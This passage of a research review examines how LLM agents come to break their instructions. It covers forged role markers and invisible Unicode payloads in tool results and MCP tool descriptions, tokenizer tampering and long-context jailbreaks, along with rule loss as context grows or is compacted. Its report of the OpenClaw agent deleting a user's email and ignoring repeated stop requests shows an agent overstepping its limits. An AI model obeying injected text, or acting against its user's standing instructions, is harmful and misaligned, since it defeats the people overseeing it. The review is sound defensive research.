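Ordinary tokens make the prompt longer, which could itself disturb the model. To check this, Zhan and colleagues kept the reserved tokens and added the same number of extra tokens elsewhere in the tool result. This changed the attack success rate by less than two percentage points, so the reserved tokens account for most of the attack's success on the first three models.

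On Qwen3 8B, most of the marker's effect came from its wording. Deng, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had already tested that model in *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* and found that splitting the markers made no difference, since the probability of the attacker's tool call fell only from 100.00% to 99.99%. Zhan and colleagues objected that a probability so close to 100% can't show an effect. Using their own measure, they found a gap of 8 percentage points between intact and split markers, which grew to 50 when they stopped the model from reasoning before it acted. Without the reserved token, the model seems to need its reasoning to work out from the text that a new turn has begun.

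The operator runs the tokenizer, so can turn off the conversion of text to reserved tokens. A standard option in Hugging Face's tokenizers does this, but only for tokens that the configuration file declares as special. Zhan and colleagues checked the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face and found that in 255 of them the option misses the tokens that mark tool calls and tool results. In every model they tested with this gap, forgeries that used only those tokens still succeeded 9 to 20 percentage points more often because of them.

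Even if the gap were closed completely, attackers could still imitate role markers in ordinary text, which works even on recent closed models. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) combined fake markers with text that reads like a user's request, placed the result in the output of an agent's tools, and compared it with the same request from the real user. In AgentDojo's workplace tasks, Claude Opus 5 carried out 28.6% of the malicious requests when the user made them and 29.7% when they came from the forged message. The figures for GPT-5.4 were 49.8% and 47.8%. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the largest relative drop, from 34.8% to 22.0%.

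These models refuse many malicious requests no matter who sends them, so Edelman and colleagues also built a test with ordinary office tasks, such as forwarding an email. The forged message succeeded more than 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5%. The attacker in the test could insert any characters, but a real tool might remove or alter some of them.

Zhan and colleagues used one fixed forgery per model for their main comparison, so their results for ordinary tokens probably understate what a determined attacker can do. When they later searched more than a hundred alternative spellings, the best one succeeded 92% of the time on Llama 3.1 without any reserved tokens, close to the 98% with them. Deng and colleagues automated a similar search and reported an average attack success rate of 80% on AgentDojo across seven closed models, compared with 40%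 for a plain-language injection. They also found more than 70 vendor-confirmed vulnerabilities in commercial products.

An operator might instead delete anything in a tool result that resembles a marker. This stops exact copies, but attackers can misspell the markers. Chang, Jun and Lee changed a random 10% of the characters in their forged templates, and the attack still beat the plain version on all three models tested. In *MetaBreak*, Zhu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) replaced special tokens with ordinary tokens that the model represents in a similar way, which got their jailbreaks past filters that remove special tokens.

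Edelman and colleagues therefore check whether the model has mistaken where text came from, instead of looking for suspicious text. They trained a simple detector that uses the model's internal activity to tell whether the model is treating each token as tool output. The server can always identify which tokens came from a tool, so it can flag any part of a tool result that the model is treating as the user's words. In their tests, this separated clean from forged conversations almost perfectly. The method can't catch an injection that doesn't pretend to come from someone else, and it needs access to the model's internals, so a firm that rents a model would have to rely on the provider.

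### Characters that people can't see

Anyone who opens the document can see forged markers, but a message can also be hidden in characters that take up no space on the screen. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes zero-width characters, which control how neighbouring letters join or break, and tag characters, which once labelled the language of a text. A tokenizer converts both into tokens like any others, so the model receives text that a human reviewer doesn't see.

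*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested whether models follow instructions written in invisible characters. Each of 30 trivia questions contained a hidden instruction to give a particular wrong answer. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic produced 8,308 answers, some with a tool for running Python code. In some runs, the system prompt told the model that hidden characters were present or explained how to decode them.

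Across all hidden messages, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the hidden answer 17% of the time without the tool and 71% with it, and GPT-5.2 went from 0.1% to 21%. Models that complied typically wrote a short program to decode the characters. But these averages include runs with hints. Without hints or tools, no model complied more than 1.1% of the time, and with tools alone the rate was between 0% and 11%. With both, the rate reached 98% to 100% for the most susceptible combinations of model and encoding.

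The supplier can't write hints into the firm's system prompt, so the low figures are closer to his chances of success. An attacker who writes a tool's description could do better, because that description goes into the prompt. He would also need to choose an encoding that works on the model. With hints and tools, GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the zero-width messages and almost none of the tag messages, while Claude Opus 4 followed every tag message and about half to two-thirds of the zero-width ones. Graves notes that an attacker could include both encodings.

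Tool descriptions are a realistic place to hide text. Many coding agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in which an outside server supplies each tool's name and description. The user approves the server once, and the descriptions go into the model's context on every turn. In *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, Rashidi (2026) tested eight ways of delivering hostile text through this channel. All eight reached the context and four passed a keyword filter, but only the one written in Unicode tag characters was also invisible in the approval window. The results were the same with three separately written server libraries.

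Rashidi measured what text reaches the model's context, but not how the model responds to it. He simulated the approval window by removing invisible characters and wrote the keyword filter himself as a simple example. The study therefore shows that MCP lets hidden text through, but not how often an agent would obey it or which commercial products would miss it.

Cleaning works much better against zero-width characters than against forged markers, because most documents don't need zero-width characters. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested this on detectors of AI-written text. Removing the characters restored 97% of the altered documents exactly, and the others differed only because the cleaning also standardised some characters in the originals. After the attack, one detector wrongly labelled 98.5% of human-written texts as AI-written, and cleaning reduced this to 1%.

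Deleting every zero-width character would corrupt legitimate text, since some Indian scripts and many combined emoji need them. Graves recommends removing the tag characters, but only those zero-width sequences that look like encoded messages. Rashidi proposes that the approval window show a placeholder for any character it can't display, or reject the description until someone has cleaned it. An invoice system could do the same, so that the person approving a payment sees everything the agent reads.

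### Tampering with the tokenizer file

An attacker with access to the firm's systems could change the tokenizer instead of the text. NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* points out that many tokenizers load from a plain text file, which is much easier to edit than a model's weights. In its example, the attacker gives the word "deny" the number that belongs to "allow". An instruction to deny all unauthorised users then reaches the model as an instruction to allow them. The same trick can work on the model's output, so that the model outputs "deny" but the software prints "allow".

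This attack requires permission to change the tokenizer file, its local copy or the online source it comes from. A hostile document therefore can't carry it out, and the attacker needs a break-in or a supply-chain attack. The main advantage for the attacker is that the change is hard to notice, because the weights stay the same and a log that records only text may show the correct words. NVIDIA recommends tracking versions of the tokenizer, checking the file each time the program loads it, and logging tokens as well as text.

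### Access and evidence

The quirks that require the most access to exploit have the least evidence on agents. An attacker can use forged markers by putting them in a document that the agent will read, with no other access.

| Quirk | Access the attacker needs | Shown on a tool-using agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual split of a harmful request | Control of the token numbers; the search also needs output probabilities | No, only on chat models and safety classifiers |
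| Glitch token in a harmful request | Ordinary typed text | No, only on chat models |
| Filter and model split text differently | Ordinary typed text | No, only on text classifiers |
| Forged marker that becomes a reserved token | Text in something the agent reads, and a server that converts it | Yes, on open-weight models (Zhan and colleagues) |
| Forged marker that stays ordinary text | Text in something the agent reads | Yes, including recent closed models (Edelman and colleagues) |
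| Invisible characters | Text in something the agent reads; high success rates also needed hints in the prompt | Partly: models with a code tool gave hidden trivia answers (Graves) |
| Altered tokenizer file | Permission to change files on the system or at their source | No, NVIDIA shows only the change in tokens |

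## Do agents follow their instructions less reliably as the context fills up?

Many agents follow their instructions less reliably as the context fills up, and the decline can start long before the window is full. An agent can stop applying an instruction that is still in its context, so the employee's €5,000 limit can fail without any strange token or forged marker. How often this happens depends heavily on the model and the rule. The newest models are much better at finding a fact in a long text, but there is less evidence that they keep applying a rule given much earlier.

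### Rules that stay in the window but stop working

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, tested this with 103 tasks in areas such as email, finance and file management. In one example, the user asks an agent to clean up an inbox but to get approval before deleting anything. After discussing other things, the user asks the agent to continue with the inbox. Shen and colleagues varied the length of the conversation in between and whether the user repeated the rule on returning. The long version had about 6,000 tokens of history, none of it hostile. The table shows how often each agent finished the task but broke the rule, averaged over five runs of every task.

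| Model | Short history, rule repeated | Short history, not repeated | Long history, rule repeated | Long history, not repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 9.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 9.7% |
| Qwen-3.6 | 5.8% | 5.8% | 0.6% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.5% | 4.1% | 2.5% | 31.1% |
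| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 4.9% | 17.5% | 25.0% |

GPT-5.5 followed the rule less reliably only when the history was long and the user didn't repeat the rule. It still applied the unrepeated rule after a short history, so the wording of the request can't fully explain the failures, even if an agent could reasonably take an unrepeated rule to have lapsed.

Models can often state the rule they are breaking, so forgetting isn't the whole explanation either. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) gave seven models a lasting rule, such as answering in exactly three bullet points, and continued the conversation for up to 12 turns. They then made two copies of each conversation. In one, the model answered the next question, and in the other it was asked to restate the rule. In 88.6% of the failures, the model could state the rule but didn't follow it.

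These were chats without tools, and their length had little effect on average. Models satisfied both the rule and the current request 90.9% of the time at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. Models differed far more from one another. DeepSeek-v4-Flash succeeded every time, while Gemini-3.1-Pro averaged 62.4% and lost 10 percentage points between the early and late turns. Twelve turns may be too few to show a decline in the others, since the long histories in Shen and colleagues' test had at least 56.

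Even if a violation is unlikely at each opportunity, the chance of at least one grows over a long job, as the earlier formula for repeated attempts shows. Shen and colleagues prove that the attempts don't have to be independent. If the chance of a violation at each opportunity never falls below p, whatever has happened so far, the chance of at least one is at least as high as the formula gives. The proof doesn't show that real agents have such a minimum failure rate, and a check outside the model that blocks the payment would remove that minimum.

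### Attention, position and training

The usual explanation is that a long context dilutes the model's attention. Before writing each token, the model gives every earlier token i a score, s_i, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

w_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j).

A token with a larger weight has more influence on what comes next. Suppose the employee's limit takes up 20 tokens, and exp(s) is 50 for each of them and 1 for every other token. With 1,000 other tokens in the context, the limit gets 1,000/2,000, or half the attention. With 99,000 other tokens, it gets 1%. Dilution isn't inevitable, because a real model computes many sets of weights, in parts called attention heads, and can learn to give important text higher scores.

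An instruction's position in the prompt may also matter. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2024) found that models used information at the start or end of a long prompt better than information in the middle. Training is another possible cause, because developers do most safety training on short text, and models may not apply what they learned from it to long inputs.

The best evidence for dilution comes from safety classifiers. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 classifiers on harmful passages hidden in harmless Wikipedia text. On average, they caught 76% of the passages in 256-word inputs but only 25% in inputs of about 32,800 words. In a control that filled inputs of the same lengths with copies of the harmful passage, detection fell only from 85% to 68%, so most of the original loss came from the harmless text rather than from length itself.

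They also measured attention in six of the classifiers. Attention to the harmful passage fell by only a factor of three to five as the input grew 128-fold, so the models partly compensated for the extra text. Artificially increasing that attention in the 5% of heads that focused most consistently on such passages raised detection by up to 6.4 percentage points, while the same change to randomly chosen heads had no effect. Attention therefore affects detection, but increasing it in a few heads recovered only a small part of the loss.

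Repeating an instruction should help if dilution is the cause. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tests this on agents that handle both images and text. Showing the model the original harmful request and image again before its final answer cut the rate of failed refusals by 7.6% on average. In Shen and colleagues' test, repeating the rule nearly eliminated violations by GPT-5.5. But repetition also moves the rule closer to the end of the context and signals that it still applies, so these results don't show whether dilution or position is the cause.

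### Length or the number of steps?

An agent with a long context has usually also taken many steps, and errors accumulate over those steps. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tried to separate the effects of context length and number of steps with simple tasks such as tracking account balances. The models received the same operations one per turn with the full history, one per turn with a shortened history, or all in a single prompt. In all three arrangements, success fell as the number of operations grew, and it fell fastest with the shortened history. Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline, not the length of the context.

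This conclusion is slightly too strong, because shortening the history also removed the models' own earlier working, which they may have needed. The tasks were also artificial and the models fairly old. Still, the result gives good reason to doubt that attention causes every failure in a long run. In a separate task, the agent had to follow a hidden chain using its own tool calls. GPT-4o mini succeeded every time with four steps, 20% of the time with eight and 7% with sixteen.

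The number of rules also affects how reliably models follow them. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) reports on 15 models that had to satisfy several constraints in one answer. With nine constraints, the average chance of satisfying all of them fell below 4%, although GPT-5.5 did much better than the other models. An agent that picks up new rules as it works could therefore become less reliable even if its context stayed short.

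In realistic tasks these causes act together. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, describes web agents whose success rate fell from 40–50% on short versions of a task to below 10% when the same task was embedded in a long history. The information they needed was still in the context window. Most failures happened because the agents lost track of the goal and kept repeating the same unproductive actions, not because they failed to find the information.

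### Agents with million-token windows

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) kept each task the same and varied only the amount of padding around it, up to 200,000 tokens. The tasks came from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful and harmless tasks with simulated tools. The researchers chose the easiest version of each task, with step-by-step instructions, so that any failure would probably come from the padding. In their main test, the padding was random tokens placed after the task.

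| Model | Stated window | Performance with padding | Refusals of harmful tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million | Halved on harmless tasks by 200,000 tokens, from 80% to 40% | Rose from about 5% to about 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | Dropped sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, to zero by 200,000 | Fell from about 80%, to about 10% in one account and about 40% in another |
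| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | Fell by 10 percentage points on harmless tasks | Dipped slightly, then jumped near the limit |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 | Fell slightly on harmful tasks | Stayed very high |

Hadeliya and colleagues' summary says that results for the two models with the largest context windows dropped by more than 50% by 100,000 tokens. The drop was clearest in Grok 4 Fast, where it occurred within the first 5% of the model's stated window. The paper gives two different figures for Grok's refusals, about 10% in the abstract and a fall by half in the results section.

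Changes in refusal rates don't directly show how much more or less dangerous the agents became. Grok refused less often at 200,000 tokens, but at that length it couldn't complete even harmless tasks. GPT-4.1-nano refused more often, but Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than its safety training triggered some of those refusals. A few refusals came after the agent had started work, when it might already have done some harm.

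Random tokens are also an unusually harsh test, since real agents rarely read pages of random text. GPT-4.1-nano did better when the padding was fiction or encyclopedia articles. It did worst when the padding was descriptions of other tasks, which is closer to what a busy agent might have in its history. Padding after the task, as when an agent receives a request and then reads a long document, did more damage than padding before it, both for this model and for Grok.

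### Do prohibitions fade faster than requirements?

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports that in long contexts, agents gradually stop obeying prohibitions but keep following rules that require an action. This would be a serious security problem, because many security rules are prohibitions, such as never revealing a password. An operator who checked only for required items, such as a reference number in each answer, would not notice the violations.

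The study tested 12 models in 4,416 trials. In each trial, an agent investigated a fault in a simulated web application. At turn 2, it read a policy file with eight formatting rules (three requirements and five prohibitions). Between turns 5 and 25, the user asked for a detailed report, and a program checked the report against every rule. Gamage reports results for individual rules for only four models. One of them, Gemma 4 31B, followed nearly all the rules at every depth. The table shows how often the other three complied at turns 5 and 25.

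| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Nemotron 120B | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin with a status label | 100% → 100% | 57% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Include the incident number | 100% → 100% | 37% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| End with an audit tag | 100% → 100% | 43% → 87% | 47% → 33% |
| No bullet points | 73% → 20% | 77% → 63% | 60% → 10% |
| No code blocks | 100% → 53% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 93% |
| No headers | 100% → 87% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
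| No first person | 100% → 97% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 93% |
| No use of "however" | 100% → 100% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 100% |

The figures support a narrower claim than the one in the title. Compliance with the ban on bullet points fell in all three models, and compliance with the ban on code blocks fell substantially in Mistral. The models mostly kept following the other prohibitions. Qwen was unreliable from the start on one requirement, the audit tag. Bullet points are a natural format for a detailed incident report, so the declines may have more to do with rules that conflict with a model's habits than with prohibitions in general.

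Repetition may also explain part of the difference. Once an agent has written the status label several times, it has its own examples to copy. Obeying a prohibition leaves no visible example, and breaking it with a single bullet point gives the model a violation to copy. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of repetition from fading attention. The agent also read the rules in a file it had opened, not in its system prompt, and may have given them less weight for that reason. Whether a ban on revealing passwords would fade in the same way is untested.

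An attacker might try to speed up the decline by filling the context with harmless material. Gamage simulated this by adding descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in all. At turn 5, the added text lowered Qwen's compliance with the bullet-point rule from 60% to 10% and Mistral's from 73% to 50%, but by turn 25 it made almost no difference. In two other models, Gamage compared the tool descriptions with neutral text of similar length. Length alone accounted for 38% of the effect in Gemini 2.5 Flash and none of it in Llama 3.3 70B. In both models, the content of the added text mattered more than its length, which doesn't fit the idea that extra text simply dilutes the instructions.

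### Long prompts as jailbreaks

A user who wants a forbidden answer can exploit a large window more directly. In many-shot jailbreaking, which Anil, Durmus and colleagues described in 2024, the attacker fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, and puts the real request at the end. The model continues the pattern. If L is the negative logarithm of the probability of the harmful answer and n is the number of examples, the researchers found that L falls roughly as a power law:

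L ≈ C · n^(−α).

If α were 0.5, for instance, four times as many examples would halve L. Ordinary safety training raised C but did not reduce α, so the attack needed more examples but could still work. A model could therefore resist short versions of the attack and still fail against a long enough one.

Those prompts are full of harmful text, which a filter can look for. In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) padded harmful requests with only harmless text on the same topic. They tested 80 requests on four models and counted a success only when a classifier judged that the answer fulfilled the request.

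| Model | Without padding | With long, relevant padding | Many-shot, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7% | 58.8% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23.7% | 42.5% | 22.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 29% | 50.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 58% | 54.5% | 12.5% |

Mistral refused less often as the padding grew, but its answers also got worse, so the attack worked no better. Padding helps an attacker only while the model can still do the task. Unrelated padding had much less effect on Llama.

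The position of the request also mattered. With 20,000 tokens of context, attacks worked best when the harmful request came before the padding, and a browser agent running on GPT-4o showed the same pattern. Shah and colleagues suggest that refusals in safety training usually come immediately after the harmful request, so the model has little training in refusing after a long gap. They recommend placing the user's request at the end of the prompt. The effect of position fits Hadeliya and colleagues' finding that padding does more damage when it comes after a task, though in their experiment the agents also became worse at harmless tasks.

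Length may nevertheless be a smaller problem than having to infer the request. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) took 100 harmful requests and either stated each one in full or split it into fragments that were incomplete on their own. They put both versions into prompts of the same length, which contained up to 64,000 tokens of old books and ended with the same neutral question. The table shows how often 15 models avoided fully carrying out the harmful request.

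| Surrounding text | Request stated in full | Two fragments to combine | Chain of three fragments | Four fragments with an unstated link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 60% | 54% | 52% |
| 16,000 tokens | 96% | 46% | 43% | 40% |
| 64,000 tokens | 95% | 45% | 41% | 40% |

Adding 64,000 tokens of padding to a stated request lowered safety by 5 percentage points, while splitting the request without padding lowered it by at least 40. Padding also made split requests riskier, but nearly all of that effect appeared by 16,000 tokens. Gemini-3-flash was among the exceptions to these averages, avoiding every stated request without padding but only 55% of them at 64,000 tokens.

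When Fu and colleagues split harmless requests in the same way, GPT-oss-20b reconstructed at least 95% of them at every length, so the models weren't simply failing to understand the fragments. The position of the fragments made little difference. This doesn't contradict Shah and colleagues, because they moved a complete request around the prompt, while every prompt in Fu and colleagues' test ended with the same question. More reasoning helped. With 64,000 tokens of text, GPT-oss-120b avoided 12% of the split requests at its lowest reasoning setting and 63% at its highest. This suggests that the model often put the request together without judging whether it was harmful.

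### Have longer windows reduced the effect?

A larger context window lets an agent read more text but doesn't guarantee that the agent will use it well. Chroma's *Context Rot* found that 18 models of the GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 generation became less reliable on longer inputs, even in simple tasks, and even though many of them had near-perfect scores on the standard test of finding one sentence in a long document.

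*The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) repeated 50 well-known experiments on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. It classifies the difficulty of finding facts in the middle of a long context as "expired", meaning that a fifth or less of the original effect remains. Models still sometimes fail to follow instructions over several turns and are still susceptible to jailbreaks, though both effects have weakened. *Lost in the Middle* is therefore a poor guide to current models, but there is still some support for the worry that agents follow old instructions less reliably as the context fills up.

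OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the September 2026 model scored 96.3% on a retrieval test with eight targets hidden in 512,000 to 1 million tokens, compared with 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also acknowledges that earlier models sometimes treated a new message as a new goal and lost track of earlier constraints, and says Astra is better at avoiding this. The retrieval score can't confirm that improvement, because a model may find and even recite a rule without obeying it.

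There is less evidence on how the latest models behave in long conversations. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests for undesirable conduct such as flattery, includes Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra. Grok 4.7, the best performer, failed at least one check in 32% of opening replies and in 39% of longer conversations. But a longer conversation has more replies in which to fail, and the test doesn't measure whether models obey a user's standing instructions. Shen and colleagues' experiment is more informative about that, although it did not include Astra. GPT-5.5 broke rules after only 6,000 tokens of history, so a larger context window would not have helped it.

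## What happens to an agent's instructions when its history is summarised?

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, reported that the agent OpenClaw had deleted her email against her instructions. OpenClaw is an open-source program that can run continuously and act on a user's accounts. Yue writes, in a post reproduced by Willison (2026), that she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. On her real inbox, the agent began deleting messages in bulk and kept running commands after she had told it three times to stop. She had to run to the computer that hosted it and shut it down.

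Yue says that her inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that the agent lost her original instruction in the process. Her account is the only evidence for this cause. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes the explanation to her and describes only an attempt to delete emails, while an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* says hundreds were lost. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* adds that Yue had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, and wondered whether she had missed one. None of these accounts includes the summary that the harness wrote, which could settle the question. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored her new messages. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw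 wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, readers told her that OpenClaw has a built-in stop command, the single word "stop", but her messages were longer.

Her explanation is at least plausible. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on gpt-oss-120b a similar inbox and instruction. They compacted its history once it passed 100,000 tokens, then sent a message such as "continue" that didn't authorise any deletions. The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted some afterwards in 30. This happened in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction and 28 of the 75 where it didn't.

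Repeating the rule straight after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one session that Wang and colleagues print, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails. A reminder may not be enough to correct that kind of error.

### What the harness keeps

Harnesses compact an agent's history in several ways, and how likely a rule is to survive depends on the method and on where the rule was. The table shows what would happen to the €5,000 limit if the employee gave it in her first message to the invoice agent.

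| Method | What the agent has afterwards | The limit |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | System prompt and a summary written by a model, sometimes with recent turns | Survives only if the summary repeats it |
| Dropping the oldest turns | System prompt and recent turns | Lost |
| Keeping the first turn and the latest ones | System prompt, first message and recent turns | Kept |
| Clearing old tool results | The conversation without the text of old invoices | Kept, until the harness also has to summarise |

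Harnesses usually shorten an agent's history by summarising it, typically when the context is 90–95% full. Most leave the system prompt, the fixed text that opens the context, unchanged. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) describes two ways of doing this. The open-source agents OpenClaw and Hermes Agent keep the system prompt separate from the history they summarise. Codex and DeepSeek's harness include it in what the summarising model reads, but still pass it on unchanged.

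The user's own messages are less protected. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) compares three compaction methods for a single coding harness. One keeps every user message word for word, another keeps a shortened version of the first request, and the third relies on the summary to restate what the user said. An employee who types a spending limit into the chat usually can't tell which method her agent uses.

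### Why summaries leave rules out

A summary of an agent's history is meant to let the agent carry on working, so it records the goal, the progress so far and the next steps. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) suggest that rules drop out because an agent doesn't need them to continue, "only to continue correctly". For example, an agent paying invoices has to know which invoice comes next, but it can pay that invoice without knowing the payment limit.

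One study tested how well summaries preserve instructions, using ProgramBench, in which an agent has to rebuild a program from scratch. The first message sets three rules: no copying the original, no using the internet, and no wrapping or deriving from the original program. Although the summarising prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules on average, and the tenth left out 1.93. The loss compounds because the harness writes each new summary from the previous one, and nothing restores a missing rule. Models differed widely. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51.

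Real coding sessions showed a similar pattern. Salle and colleagues extracted 269 user constraints from 44 sessions between people and agents, and checked each against the next summary. The summaries kept 81% of the constraints overall, but lost 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of instructions about what to leave alone, compared with 6% of feature requests. An instruction not to touch a file may exist only in the conversation, whereas a feature usually leaves traces in the code that the agent can reread.

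Wang and colleagues report much heavier losses. In their main test, summaries and other compaction methods kept an average of only 17% of users' rules. They mostly used smaller open-weight models to write the summaries and built many of the histories by joining separate conversations, so a single rule sat among a great deal of unrelated text. Salle and colleagues also counted feature requests as constraints, which raises their average. Their 81% average is probably closer to what users of good coding agents experience, but it hides the losses among the rules that matter most for security.

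Users can make a rule slightly more likely to survive summarisation, though no wording made survival reliable. In one summarising setup, calling a rule important raised its survival rate from 9% to 22%. Rules near the end of the history generally survived more often than rules near the start, and summaries of shorter histories kept more rules.

Summaries can also introduce false rules. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) found that a small share of agents' own summaries contained statements about permissions or requirements that contradicted the record. One summary turned the rejection of one action into a general requirement for approval.

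### From a missing rule to a forbidden action

Losing a rule does no harm if the agent would have behaved properly anyway. In Salle and colleagues' runs, cheating began before the first compaction, so lost rules can't explain why it started. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measures more directly whether losing a rule leads an agent to break it, using a benchmark called ConstraintRot. Each session begins with a rule, continues with a long stretch of ordinary work, and ends with a request that would break the rule. One rule forbids sending email outside the company, and the final request is to email an outside lawyer. A program checks whether the agent's last tool call has the forbidden effect.

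If v(M, H) is the probability that model M breaks the rule when it has history H, the effect of compaction is

Δ = v(M, [C(H); r]) − v(M, [H; r]),

where C(H) is the compacted history and r is the final request. The request is the same in both terms, so the difference comes from replacing the history.

Chen ran nine tasks three times each on seven models under seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes. The table shows how often each model broke the rule in five of those conditions. The last two columns involve an attacker.

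| Model | No rule given | Rule in full history | After compaction | Compaction with bulk text added | Compaction with a planted instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% | 48% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% | 44% | 41% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% | 26% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% | 0% | 0% |
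| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% | 19% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% | 7% | 22% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% | 26% | 28% |

The models never broke a rule that was still in their full history, but they broke rules in 30% of episodes after compaction. Chen points out that DeepSeek did worse after compaction than with no rule, and suggests that the summary made the pending task look normal. But each cell has only 27 episodes and the gap is about six, so it could easily be chance.

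The effect of compaction depended heavily on the type of rule. Five of the tasks used organisational rules, such as a $100 spending limit, a required region for deployments or a ban on writing emails in other languages. The other four used general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Compaction raised violations by an average of 50 percentage points for the organisational rules and 6 for the safety norms. Models have learned in training to refuse requests that break safety norms, so they often refuse even when the summary has dropped the rule. They can't learn from training that a particular firm requires approval above €5,000. The smaller increase for safety norms therefore doesn't mean that summaries keep them more often.

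The effect of compaction also depended on where the rule came from. Chen gave three models the same organisational rules through four channels. Compaction had no effect on a rule in the system prompt, but it raised violations by 50 points when the rule came from the user, 45 when it came from a stored memory and 33 when it came from a tool's output.

### Tracing the failure to the summary

The agents broke the rule in none of the 90 episodes where it survived compaction and in 38% of the 315 where it didn't. These figures come from five of the models and include the episodes with attacks. Another language model judged whether each rule had survived, and a simple keyword search gave similar violation rates of 1% and 43%. Losing the rule may not have caused the violations, since the sessions whose summaries lose a rule might be harder in other ways.

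Chen therefore edited the summaries directly, using GLM-5.1 as the agent. GLM broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary omitted it, and never when the rule was put back into the same summary. It also never broke the rule in an uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens, so length did not cause the violations here. In longer histories, by contrast, compliance declines gradually, and agents sometimes break a rule that is still in their context.

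A second test separated the model that writes the summary from the model that acts on it. Three models filled both roles in every combination, with 15 episodes each on the organisational rules.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM had seemed immune in the main test, but it broke the rules in 53% of episodes when it acted on DeepSeek's summaries, so its own good summaries had been protecting it. Chen concludes that violations depend on the summariser and not the agent, but the first row shows that the agent matters too. With DeepSeek writing all the summaries, DeepSeek as an agent broke the rules almost three times as often as Claude. The summary determines whether the agent has the rule, and the agent's own tendencies affect what it does when the rule is missing.

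Developers sometimes use a cheaper model to write summaries, and this result shows why that choice affects safety as well as quality. A firm could test its agent thoroughly, then switch to a cheaper summariser that leaves out rules the agent had always followed.

### Would this happen in ordinary use?

Chen's single-author study probably reports higher violation rates than ordinary use would produce, because its main test forced every session to compact into a tight word limit. When Chen varied the limit, summaries of up to 300 words kept the rule 88% of the time and led to violations in 7% of episodes. At 15 words, an impractically tight limit, summaries kept the rule 23% of the time and led to violations in 28% of episodes. However, repeated compaction could raise the rate in ordinary use. Violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds, and a long job might involve many more. In Salle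 and colleagues' runs, the GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run at the lowest threshold.

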